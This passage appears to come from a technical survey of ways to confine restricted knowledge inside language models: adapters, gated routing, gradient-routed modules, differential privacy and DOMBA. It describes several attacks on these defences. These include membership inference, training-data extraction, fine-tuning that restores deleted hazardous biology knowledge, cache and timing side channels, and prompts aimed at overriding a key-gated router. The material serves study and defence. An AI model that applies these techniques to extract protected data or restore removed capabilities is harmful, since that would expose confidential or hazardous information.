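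The system excludes a compartment by removing its expert and its row. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

The full version of FlexOlmo combined a public expert with seven others and had 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active at a time. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41%, but 52.4 is only about 24% higher than 42.4. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data at once, using about twice the computation, scored 51.5. Without the training that prepares experts to work together, FlexOlmo's score dropped to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9. These results are the best evidence so far that separately trained parts can be useful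 in combination, although standard school and coding tests seldom require facts from two secret compartments at once.

A firm that copies Shi and colleagues' design should leave out the optional tuning after the model is assembled. This step tunes all the router rows together on public documents that resemble each organisation's private data. A classifier trained on that private data selects the documents, so the selection reflects what the data contains. If the acquisition files are about valve makers, the tuning set will contain public articles about valve makers, which will affect the engineering row that Chen uses. In the full version, the step added only 1.1 points to the average score.

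### LOCKET and its learned router

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) returns to a learned router, but this one learns nothing about the documents. In the paper's system, LOCKET, each group has a secret key, which an engineer adds to the model's vocabulary as a single token. The user puts the key at the start of the prompt, and the router uses the model's internal state at that position to select exactly one adapter. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing later in the prompt can affect the choice. Without a valid key, the request goes to a "defended" adapter trained on documents in which a program has masked names and other personal details.

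The router learned from about 24,000 artificial examples of valid, damaged and missing keys, so restricted records can't influence it. It sent all 3,922 test prompts to the right adapter, including prompts written to make it ignore the rules. Its designers also tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in the key's position, and only the real key activated the revealing adapter. They say this second result depends on the router's training examples and advise repeating the check for every new router. A conventional program that looks up the key in a table would make the same decision without the check, so the case for a neural network here is weak.

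A larger problem is that people without a key still get answers influenced by the restricted documents, because the defended adapter they fall back to trains on those documents with only some words removed. Shaaban and Elmahallawy found that an attacker could tell whether a court case had been in the adapter's training data with an AUC of 0.63, and that training the adapter with differential privacy reduced this to 0.50, no better than guessing. Sending people without a key to the plain public model would remove the influence altogether.

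### What the guarantee does not cover

Records can still be mislabelled, as when an engineer copies Harlow's price into a design memo, but separate adapters make the mistake easier to fix. The firm corrects the label and retrains one adapter, which Fleshman and Van Durme found takes up to 80 times less work than fine-tuning again on all the data. It must also rebuild any merged or Union adapters that used the memo and delete old copies. If the same fact legitimately appears in two compartments, both adapters may learn it, and relabelling won't prevent that.

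The guarantee also assumes that the shared base model contains nothing restricted, since anything in it is open to every user. A firm could break this assumption by starting from last year's in-house model, or from a public model trained on documents that had been leaked to the web. A check for leaks between adapters could miss this problem, because the model would output the secret whichever adapter was attached.

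Adapters can also be stolen. LOCKET's adapters for a model with about a billion weights take up roughly 23 megabytes each, which is small enough to email. Anyone who copies the acquisition adapter can attach it to the public model at home. That thief gets only one compartment, whereas stealing a single shared model would expose all of them. But the server's administrator can usually copy every adapter, unless the firm runs each compartment on its own machine.

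Shi and colleagues tested how much such a person could extract with a simple attack. They took 10,000 documents from the data behind their mathematics expert, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The attack extracted 1.6% of the documents (160) from a model trained on the mathematics data alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with that expert attached. It also extracted 0.1% from the public model, which had never seen the data, apparently because some openings have only one possible continuation. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy before handing them over.

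Finally, the definition covers only what an answer contains, not how the server produces it. To save time, servers often store the intermediate values that a model calculates as it reads a prompt, and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words. Those values depend on the adapter. If the server looks them up by the text alone, and Ben and Chen begin a question with the same words, Chen's answer could start from values that the acquisition adapter has altered. This would be a direct leak, even though the system had attached the right adapter for each person.

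Storing the values separately for each set of adapters fixes this, but Chen can still sometimes test guesses about what Ben asked. If one of Ben's questions needs only the engineering expert, Chen's requests can reuse its stored values, so he can type a guess and see whether the reply starts sooner than usual. To prevent this, the server has to keep a separate store for each user, or at least for each access policy.

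Response times can also reveal activity. A server with many adapters keeps the recently used ones in fast memory and loads the others when needed. A busy day on the Harlow deal could push the engineering adapter out of memory, and Chen would notice the delay. Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume that an attacker can see response times, but they test only the content of the answers. Chen would learn that someone was using the acquisition files heavily without learning what was in them, but that might be enough to suggest that a deal was close. The firm could give each compartment its own hardware or hold every reply until a fixed time had passed, but either would reduce the savings from sharing one base model.

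## Confining knowledge to removable modules during pretraining

The adapters described so far attach to a finished base model, and they often work badly when two are used together. Other researchers separate knowledge earlier, during pretraining, the long first round of training on general text. One model trains on all the data, but the training program confines most of what it learns about each restricted subject to a separate set of weights, which an engineer can later switch off or delete.

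Most of this research is about dual-use knowledge, such as virology, which could help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon. A developer may want to offer vetted laboratories a model with this knowledge and everyone else the same model without it. A firm that wants Ben, but not Chen, to have the acquisition knowledge has much the same problem.

Researchers compare their methods with *data filtering*, which leaves the restricted text out of the training data. A model can't reveal text it wasn't trained on, so filtering is the standard to match. The all-documents rule is data filtering by access list, and both have the drawback that every combination of permissions needs its own training run.

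### Gradient routing

A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which the program calculates the correction for each weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) changed only the backward pass. Their program multiplies the corrections passing through chosen parts of the network by a mask, usually 1 to let them through or 0 to block them, based on the label on each piece of training data. The whole model still makes the prediction, but the data can change only the weights that the mask for its label allows.

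Gradient routing makes a subject removable by adding extra neurons to some layers, training the model from scratch while steering what it learns from restricted text into those neurons, and then deleting them. A little more training on permitted text repairs the damage. One experiment used a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories, and restricted any story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. When every such story had a label, data filtering held up best against attempts to retrain the model on restricted stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the restricted knowledge than filtering did, although the model also became worse at the permitted stories.

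### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found two weaknesses in the original method. Blocking corrections partway through the network distorts the corrections for earlier weights, and some shared weights still learn from restricted text. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates every correction normally and then discards those for the shared weights. If $w^s$ are the shared weights, $w^r$ the weights reserved for personnel files, and $g^r$ the part of the correction that applies to the reserved weights, a personnel record $p$ has this effect:

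$$w^s_1 = w^s_0, \qquad w^r_1 = w^r_0 - \eta\, g^r(w_0, p)$$

The program treats training text in one of three ways:

- For text labelled as restricted, the whole model runs but only the reserved weights change.
- For text known to be permitted, the program sets the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass. Only the shared weights change, and the model learns to manage without the others.
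- For unlabelled text, everything runs and everything changes, as in ordinary training.

After training, an engineer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated biology articles, 3.7% of the text, as restricted. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. After removing these, they retrained the model on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. They retrained in the same way two models trained on filtered text and one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to chosen text.

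| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the subject | Penalty in related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | not reported |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 7% |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 38% |

The penalty is the share of training compute that an ordinary model could have saved and still done as well on medicine, chemistry and earth science. On general subjects, the penalty for masking was about 6%. This slightly weaker general performance accounted for part of the masked model's resistance to retraining. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with equally weak filtered models, it resisted retraining for about as long as the model filtered for biology alone.

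The method worked less well for the authorised user. Before the module was removed, the masked model was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights reduced this figure to 30%, and removal still worked fairly well. Under the strict setting, Ben's model would learn little from the acquisition files, which would defeat the purpose of training on them.

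### GRAM

Shilov and colleagues' design makes one subject removable. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each restricted subject beside the feed-forward part of every layer. The output of that part becomes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

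where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the large shared feed-forward block, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and $m_1$ is always 1. If the modules cover personnel, engineering and acquisition in that order, Chen's switches are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and Ben's are $(1, 0, 1, 1)$. The system sets them from the access policy, so there is no learned router.

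The *core* consists of $E_1$ and all the other shared weights. Two probabilities control how much the core and the modules mix during training:

- On restricted text from subject $i$, the core and module $i$ run. The program always updates the module, and updates the core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.
- On general text, the core runs and the program updates it. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one randomly chosen module also runs and changes, which accustoms the core to working with modules switched on.

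Raising $p_{\text{as}}$ lets the core learn more from restricted text, which makes the model more capable but separates restricted knowledge from the core less well. Raising $p_{\text{cr}}$ makes the core's performance more stable as modules are switched on and off, but at very high values the core starts to depend on the modules.

### GRAM against separately filtered models

Roland and colleagues first trained a model with 26 million weights on synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics, four of them restricted. They report a *compute ratio*, where 0.8 means that the model predicts text as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. The ratio should be high for topics the user may access and low for topics the engineer has removed. The last column gives the ratio after an attacker has retrained the model on a small sample of the removed topics.

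| | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Scores on the removed topics reach 0.77 because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English, which the core learns from other stories. GRAM's similarity to filtering is therefore more informative than the score itself.

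In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on subjects it kept and on subjects it removed. With the virology module on, its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98.

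This test covered five profiles: general text alone, and general text with each one of the four subjects. Filtering needed a separate training run for each profile, while GRAM needed one run for all five. GRAM's four modules also allow 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate model for each.

Those combinations matter to Ben, who needs two compartments at once. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though training never ran more than one module at a time. When Roland and colleagues instead added adapters to a finished model and switched on all four, the model got worse at every subject. They don't know why GRAM handles the combination better. They also tested each subject separately, so the result doesn't show that GRAM can answer a question that needs facts from two subjects.

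GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. Performance on removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress in any subject is mostly progress in general language, whereas a large model also learns specialised material that it can't pick up from general text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports gradient routing on models with up to 32 billion weights, but the researchers trained adapters on a frozen model and did no pretraining.

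An agency would need far more than four modules. In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues tested up to 20 restricted topics, and scores on retained topics stayed at about 0.9. Scores on removed topics rose somewhat but stayed lower, reaching at most 0.74 before retraining and 0.84 after it.

### Absorption

Filtering misses any restricted document that has no label, so the document goes into the training data. Gradient routing handles missing labels better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Suppose the acquisition module has learned from labelled acquisition files to predict the usual phrases of a takeover. When the model trains on an unlabelled acquisition file, the module is running and already predicts those phrases well. The error is small, so the program makes only small corrections to the shared weights, and most of what the model learns from the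 file ends up in the module.

Cloud and colleagues saw signs of this when they tied the word "California" to one number in a model's internal state. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not tied to it.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by training a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the restricted knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights. In a separate test, unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger corrections in the reserved weights than English text did.

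GRAM benefits too. With half of all labels missing, its score on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

But absorption works only if the right module is running when the model trains on the document. In these experiments it always was, because the text had no label or the program treated it as unlabelled. A firm's documents nearly all have labels, but some are wrong. When a design memo labelled as engineering contains Harlow's price, GRAM switches the acquisition module off and trains the engineering module on the price. The firm could treat every doubtful document as unlabelled, but GRAM would then update the core and all the modules, including the ones Chen uses.

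### Is knowledge too entangled to separate?

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing a model's weights for access control is impractical. They say knowledge is spread across the whole network, and restricted knowledge is so mixed with general ability that removing one would harm the other.

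Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to separate hazardous knowledge in three mixture-of-experts models that had already finished training. In each layer, they found the eight experts used most heavily for hazardous text compared with general text. They copied these experts and weakened the originals. They then continued training so that hazardous text changed only the copies and general text changed only the original experts, while the router learned from both to send hazardous text to the copies. Finally, they deleted the copies. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%.

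| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| After deleting the copies | 63% | 64% | 70% |
| After a further clean-up with RMU | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of the cleaned model | 63% | 65% | 56% |

Deleting the copies left most of the knowledge in place, because the original experts and the attention layers still held it. The clean-up brought the scores close to chance, but fine-tuning on general instructions, without any life-science material, restored much of the hidden knowledge. When Jin and colleagues put the copies back before fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards, the scores rose less, to between 41% and 55%. A developer can do that, but someone who has stolen the cleaned model has no copies to put back, so the last row applies to them.

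Gradient routing during pretraining avoids this problem because developers choose where knowledge goes before the model learns it. The objection still partly holds, since subjects overlap. Removing biology made the Wikipedia model worse at medicine and chemistry. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm related ones, and claim only that routing improves the trade-off.

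How much this matters depends on what the firm wants to protect. Valve design doesn't depend on the price of Harlow, so a model can lose that figure without getting worse at engineering. An analyst's judgement about foreign weapons programmes is much harder to distinguish from general knowledge of physics and politics. But if restricted text never affects the core, the core can learn only from public text. Overlap between the subjects then makes the model less useful but doesn't expose the secret.

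### Restricted gradients in the core

GRAM lets restricted text affect the core. In the 800-million-weight test, $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also changed weights that every user shares. At that setting, a record that appears in four batches has a 94% chance of altering the core at least once. Roland and colleagues consider these updates to the core largely benign. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a few virology papers won't teach the core to design a virus, but under need-to-know a single record may contain the whole secret.

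On the stories, more mixing improved performance but weakened removal. Raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the score on general text from 0.90 to 0.97 and on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04. It also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89 before retraining and from 0.78 to 0.97 after retraining, which is almost no removal.

To satisfy non-interference, the firm would have to set both $p_{\text{as}}$ and $p_{\text{cr}}$ to zero and make sure that the amount of general training doesn't depend on how many restricted files there are. If only $p_{\text{as}}$ were zero, the acquisition files would still influence the core indirectly, because they shaped a module whose output, when it runs on general text, changes the model's prediction and therefore the error and the corrections to the core. Roland and colleagues varied one probability at a time and don't report a run with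 both at zero. With only $p_{\text{cr}}$ at zero, the model scored 0.98 on general text with every module off and 0.87 with one on, so Ana would get a worse general assistant whenever she used the personnel module.

Selective gradient masking has the same weakness. In the Wikipedia test, 90% of the non-biology text went into the unlabelled group. Training on that group uses the reserved weights and changes the shared weights. Absorption depends on this arrangement, so a firm can't have both absorption and strict non-interference. It has to decide whether it is more worried about missing labels or about traces of correctly labelled records.

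With both probabilities at zero, GRAM would amount to training adapters alongside the base model instead of afterwards. A firm with reliable labels might as well add adapters afterwards, since it then wouldn't have to pretrain a model. In Roland and colleagues' tests, adapters added to a base model trained only on general text did about as well as GRAM when only one module was on and all the labels were correct. GRAM did clearly better when modules were combined, but they demonstrated this only with both kinds of mixing turned on.

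Access lists also apply to individual documents, while GRAM's modules cover whole subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a system that separates data into much smaller units, where a source can be a single newspaper article. A pseudo-random number generator produces a mask for each source, so the system can recreate the mask when needed. If a firm reclassified one memo, it could in principle switch off that memo's weights without retraining. But the design deliberately lets the model learn general abilities from all sources together, and according to Roland and colleagues, unlike GRAM, it doesn't keep restricted gradients out of the shared weights. It therefore doesn't provide non-interference either.

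### Subjects and single secrets

The GRAM and masking experiments both measure how well a model predicts text about a subject, averaged over many tokens, so one secret hardly affects the result. If a test contains a million tokens and the probability the model assigns to one of them, the price of Harlow, rises from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by about 0.000004. In practice the test wouldn't include the price at all, because both groups tested their models on documents they had kept out of training.

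The retraining results have a similar limit. It took 92 million tokens of biology text to teach the model biology again, but someone looking for the price of Harlow doesn't have the acquisition files to retrain on. They would more likely fine-tune the core on other companies' deal papers and see whether it then filled in the right figure, much as fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought out other authors' books. A more direct test would be to plant canaries in the restricted files, switch off the module and calculate how many bits of each canary remain in the core. Neither paper reports such a test.

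## The view that a measured limit on leakage is enough

GRAM lets restricted text change some of the weights that every user shares, and the evidence that this does little harm comes from experiments. Supporters of differential privacy (DP) would go further and train one model on everything, then give it to everyone after calculating a limit on how much any single contribution could affect it. If that limit is low enough, the firm needs no adapters, switches or access lists for its model. Ana, Ben and Chen can all query the same weights, because no single record affects the answers much.

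Google has put this case to companies that want to fine-tune on their own data. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented differential privacy (DP) as a way to protect fine-tuning data from extraction attacks. He cited VaultGemma, a model Google had trained with DP, as proof that the method works at production scale.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a training procedure, including its random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

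$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In words: adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a very small allowance $\delta$.

Suppose Chen thinks there is a 1% chance that the training data contains a certain memo. If we ignore $\delta$, an ε of 0.1 means that he can raise his estimate to at most 1.1%, however closely he studies the model. The limit is about 7% with an ε of 2 and about 97% with an ε of 8. Because the scale is exponential, an ε of 8 is much more than four times as weak as an ε of 2.

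Non-interference is stricter than differential privacy about what a user may learn, since it allows no difference at all. But differential privacy, unlike non-interference, still gives a guarantee if someone steals the model, removes its filters and trains it further, because its limit covers the weights themselves.

### Clipping and noise

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes the ordinary training step in two places. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, describe it as follows:

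1. The program takes a batch of $B$ examples and calculates the gradient $g_i$ for each one separately.
2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a set length $C$, the program shrinks it to $C$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by $B$.
4. It adjusts the weights using the result.

The second and third steps together give

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

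where $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell-curve draw for each weight and $\sigma$ sets its size. A memo with a surprising figure in it might call for a correction of length 5. If $C$ is 0.5, the program keeps a tenth of that. No example can now move the sum by more than $C$, and the noise is large enough to blur a change of that size.

Each training step reveals a little more about the data. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total and reports the ε for the whole run. The simplest method adds up the ε values of the steps, though newer methods give a tighter bound.

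Private training adds noise to every weight it updates, so the total squared noise grows with the number of weights. The full table in the earlier LoRA example has 16.8 million weights. An adapter with 65,536 weights receives 1/256 as much squared noise, which is one reason engineers like adapters for private fine-tuning. Large batches also help, because more examples share the same amount of noise.

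### What counts as one record

A value of ε means little until someone specifies the unit it protects, which could be a sequence of tokens, a whole document, everything one person wrote, or everything in a compartment.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in nine billion. The training program split long documents into several sequences and could sample the same document up to seven times, with each repeated sequence counted as a separate unit. A 40-page valuation of Harlow might have 20,000 tokens and so fill 20 sequences, each with its own ε of at most 2.

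In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that, in practice, this means the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, though it can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. They add that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where the data divides clearly by user.

### VaultGemma

Google trained all of VaultGemma's one billion weights with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of text as Gemma 2. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores on three tests with those of a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with those of GPT-2 from 2019.

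| | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The drop in performance is largest on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts.

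Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues checked the protection by running the standard extraction test on about a million passages from the training data, and found no exact or near copies. But they detected memorization in every ordinary Gemma model they compared.

### Private fine-tuning in 2026

A firm would more likely start from an ordinary public model and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on its own files, which is much cheaper and gives better results.

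The most encouraging example comes from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a code-completion model with 4 billion weights on the company's internal repositories. They used a LoRA adapter and an ε of about 30 for each training example. On a score that measures overlap with the correct code, the public model got 69.3, the ordinary fine-tuned model 75.3 and the private one 74.8. An AI judge's ratings were less favorable, with the private model keeping about 70% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

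Membership inference had an AUC of 0.606 against the private model and 0.901 against the ordinary one. The noise may not account for all of this large drop, because the ordinary model trained on 8 million examples and the private one on 80,000. An ε of 30 allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about $10^{13}$, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection at this setting. The evidence of protection comes from the attack that Grigorenko and colleagues happened to run.

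Sha and colleagues worked with stricter limits, using 1,024 training records for each task. Their method tests different sets of layers on synthetic data, under the most damaging noise of the expected size, then fine-tunes only the best set on the real records. Tightening ε from 10 to 1 lowered average accuracy on four language tasks by about 2 percentage points for RoBERTa-Large and by about 9 for the weaker OPT-350M. The tasks were to sort sentences into a few categories, such as positive and negative reviews, which a model can do without learning any particular fact from the training records.

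How much an attacker can still learn depends on more than ε. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, ran a strong membership attack on a billion-weight model fine-tuned in several ways. With LoRA, on data similar to the model's original training text, the attack's AUC was 1.00 without DP, 0.71 at an ε of 8 and 0.52 at an ε of 0.1. Across all the methods, data that resembled the original training text was somewhat more exposed than unfamiliar data at an ε of 8, even when it was not part of that text.

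One of their results should make a firm cautious about such tests. When they retrained all the weights at an ε of 0.1, the average AUC on the familiar data was 0.75. For unrelated records, differential privacy at that ε limits the AUC to about 0.55. The records may have been related to one another, or the attack may have picked up some other difference between the two groups. If the records were related, the limit for each one would not have described the risk to them together.

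### From one record to a compartment

Need-to-know applies to whole compartments, and this is where DP runs into serious trouble. Suppose a compartment has $k$ records. Remove them one at a time, so that the training set goes from $D_0$ to $D_k$. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\delta = 0$, the whole chain gives

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_1) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_k) \in S]$$

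This rule is called group privacy. If a compartment holds 3,000 related records and each has a limit of 0.01, ten times stricter than the strictest setting Marek and colleagues tested, the limit for the whole compartment is $3{,}000 \times 0.01 = 30$. That allows a likelihood ratio of up to about $10^{13}$, so Chen could go from a 1% suspicion about what the compartment contains to being practically certain.

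The domains in the Reddit experiment by Tiwari and colleagues had between 3,000 and 900,000 samples each. At an ε of 0.01 per sample, the limit for the largest domain would be 9,000. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual rule for setting the ε per record, which is to divide the ε wanted for the group by the number of records in it. An ε of 1 for a group of 3,000 records would require about 0.0003 for each, and the noise needed for that would obscure most of what the model could learn. A nonzero $\delta$ makes the problem worse, because under the basic rule $\delta$ also grows with the size of the group.

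These are upper limits, and a real model may leak far less. A model reaches them only if every record pushes it in the same direction. But records about the same secret tend to do this, since every document that mentions the price of Harlow makes "42" more probable in similar sentences. As Sinha and McKenna say, a model trained with DP can learn facts that occur in many sequences. If it couldn't, it would learn nothing.

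If the firm instead treated each compartment as one unit, the program would clip the combined gradient of the whole acquisition compartment to length $C$ and add noise to hide it. With three compartments, the gradients would add up to a length of at most $3C$. For the adapter with 65,536 weights and a $\sigma$ of 1, the noise would typically have length $\sqrt{65{,}536}\,C = 256C$, at least 85 times that of the summed gradients. With a million units in the batch, the sum could be as long as $1{,}000{,}000\,C$, with the same noise.

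*On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021) proposes a compromise for messages inside a company. The method estimates how strongly the records are correlated and adds noise accordingly, which gives more protection than a limit per record and requires less noise than protecting whole groups. The researchers tested it on two kinds of statistical query but did not train a language model, and they leave open how well the method would work for one.

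### Facts that authorised users lose

The noise affects Ben as well as Chen. Ben is allowed to read the acquisition files, but he queries the same weights as everyone else, so if private training stops the model from learning the price of Harlow, he can't get it from the model either.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues measured this loss in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles, some of which covered AI products that appeared after its original training. They then asked it to write articles on those products and had another model check each claim against the real article. The share of correct claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With DP it was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε of 8, where the model had apparently learned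 no new facts about these products.

The private model also filled the gaps with invented details. Five computer science students checked a sample of the articles by hand. In the better articles, the source text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's, at an ε of 16. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. Ben might therefore ask for the price and be told 38 million, with no sign that the figure is wrong.

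They also tested how often a fact has to appear before a model trained with DP learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At an ε of 13 or below, it learned none of them. GPT-2 is small and old, and a larger model might need fewer repetitions, but a secret in a firm's files would seldom appear 900 times.

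A supporter of DP could reply that the model was never meant to supply secrets. The firm can use private training to teach the model style, terminology and coding habits, and let Ben retrieve the price from a store that checks his permissions. The JetBrains result supports this division of labour. But this approach gives up what Tiwari's group wanted from training, a model that absorbs restricted knowledge and uses it for people cleared to see it.

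### Two models and a cautious average

The limit can apply to the answers instead of the weights. In 2022 Antonio Ginart and colleagues introduced SUBMIX, which trains models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions so that no part has much influence on the next token. This protects whole parts of the data rather than single records. According to *DOMBA*, however, SUBMIX needs many models to give a meaningful guarantee, so each answer takes a lot of computation.

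Tom Segal, Asaf Shabtai and Yuval Elovici of Ben-Gurion University designed DOMBA to use only two models, each trained on half of the compartments. If the acquisition files are in the first half, only the first model has been trained on the price of Harlow, and DOMBA's cautious averaging of the two models' outputs is meant to keep that price out of the answers.

Segal and colleagues don't average the probabilities directly. They first divide each token's probability by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all $n$ tokens in the vocabulary $V$:

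$$r_M(t \mid c) = \frac{p_M(t \mid c)}{\left(\prod_{t' \in V} p_M(t' \mid c)\right)^{1/n}}$$

Here $c$ is the text so far and $t$ is a possible next token. A relative probability of 1 means that the model treats the token as typical. The combined model computes $f(r_1, r_2)$ for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. The function $f$ has to be *min-bounded*, meaning it never exceeds a fixed multiple of the smaller of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The minimum itself qualifies, and so does the harmonic mean, which is never more than twice the minimum.

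Suppose "42" has a relative probability of 50 in the model trained on the acquisition files and 0.5 in the other. The ordinary mean is 25.25, so "42" would still stand out. With the harmonic mean, which is $2 \times 50 \times 0.5 / 50.5$, or 0.99, it would no longer stand out from other tokens.

Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined model can favour a token. The limit depends on the typical factor by which the two models' relative probabilities differ across the whole vocabulary. When the models are combined using the minimum, the combined model's relative probability for any token is at most the lower of the two models' values times the square root of that factor. The limit for the harmonic mean is twice as high. If the models typically differ by a factor of 4 and the lower value for "42" is 0.5, "42" can reach at most $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ using the minimum. Segal and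 colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the two models can guarantee a limit below the square root.

The theorem is most useful where the models agree about nearly everything except the secret, because the limit on leakage rises when they disagree widely. The limit also applies to each token separately, so the factors can multiply over a secret several tokens long.

So far the price is hidden from Ben as well. DOMBA has a second step for him, in which the firm copies the model that hasn't seen the acquisition files and fine-tunes the copy on them. For a user cleared for those files, both models have now been trained on the price, so the cautious average no longer suppresses it. This is an advantage over DP. But Segal and colleagues tested only users with access to a single compartment. For someone like Ben, who has access to two, they suggest combining DOMBA with a mixture of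 experts.

### How DOMBA performed

They tested the system on OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, because it contained little information about the test material. One dataset had 22,742 reviews of 50 films, and the other had 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish. Each film or kind of dish represented a compartment. To measure leaks, they gave an attacker the text before a sensitive phrase, such as an actor's name, and checked how well the attacker could tell the real phrase from a substitute.

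| | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, reviews | Attack AUC, recipes | Attack AUC, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model per compartment | 27.9 | 54.2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| SUBMIX | 25.4 | 48.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
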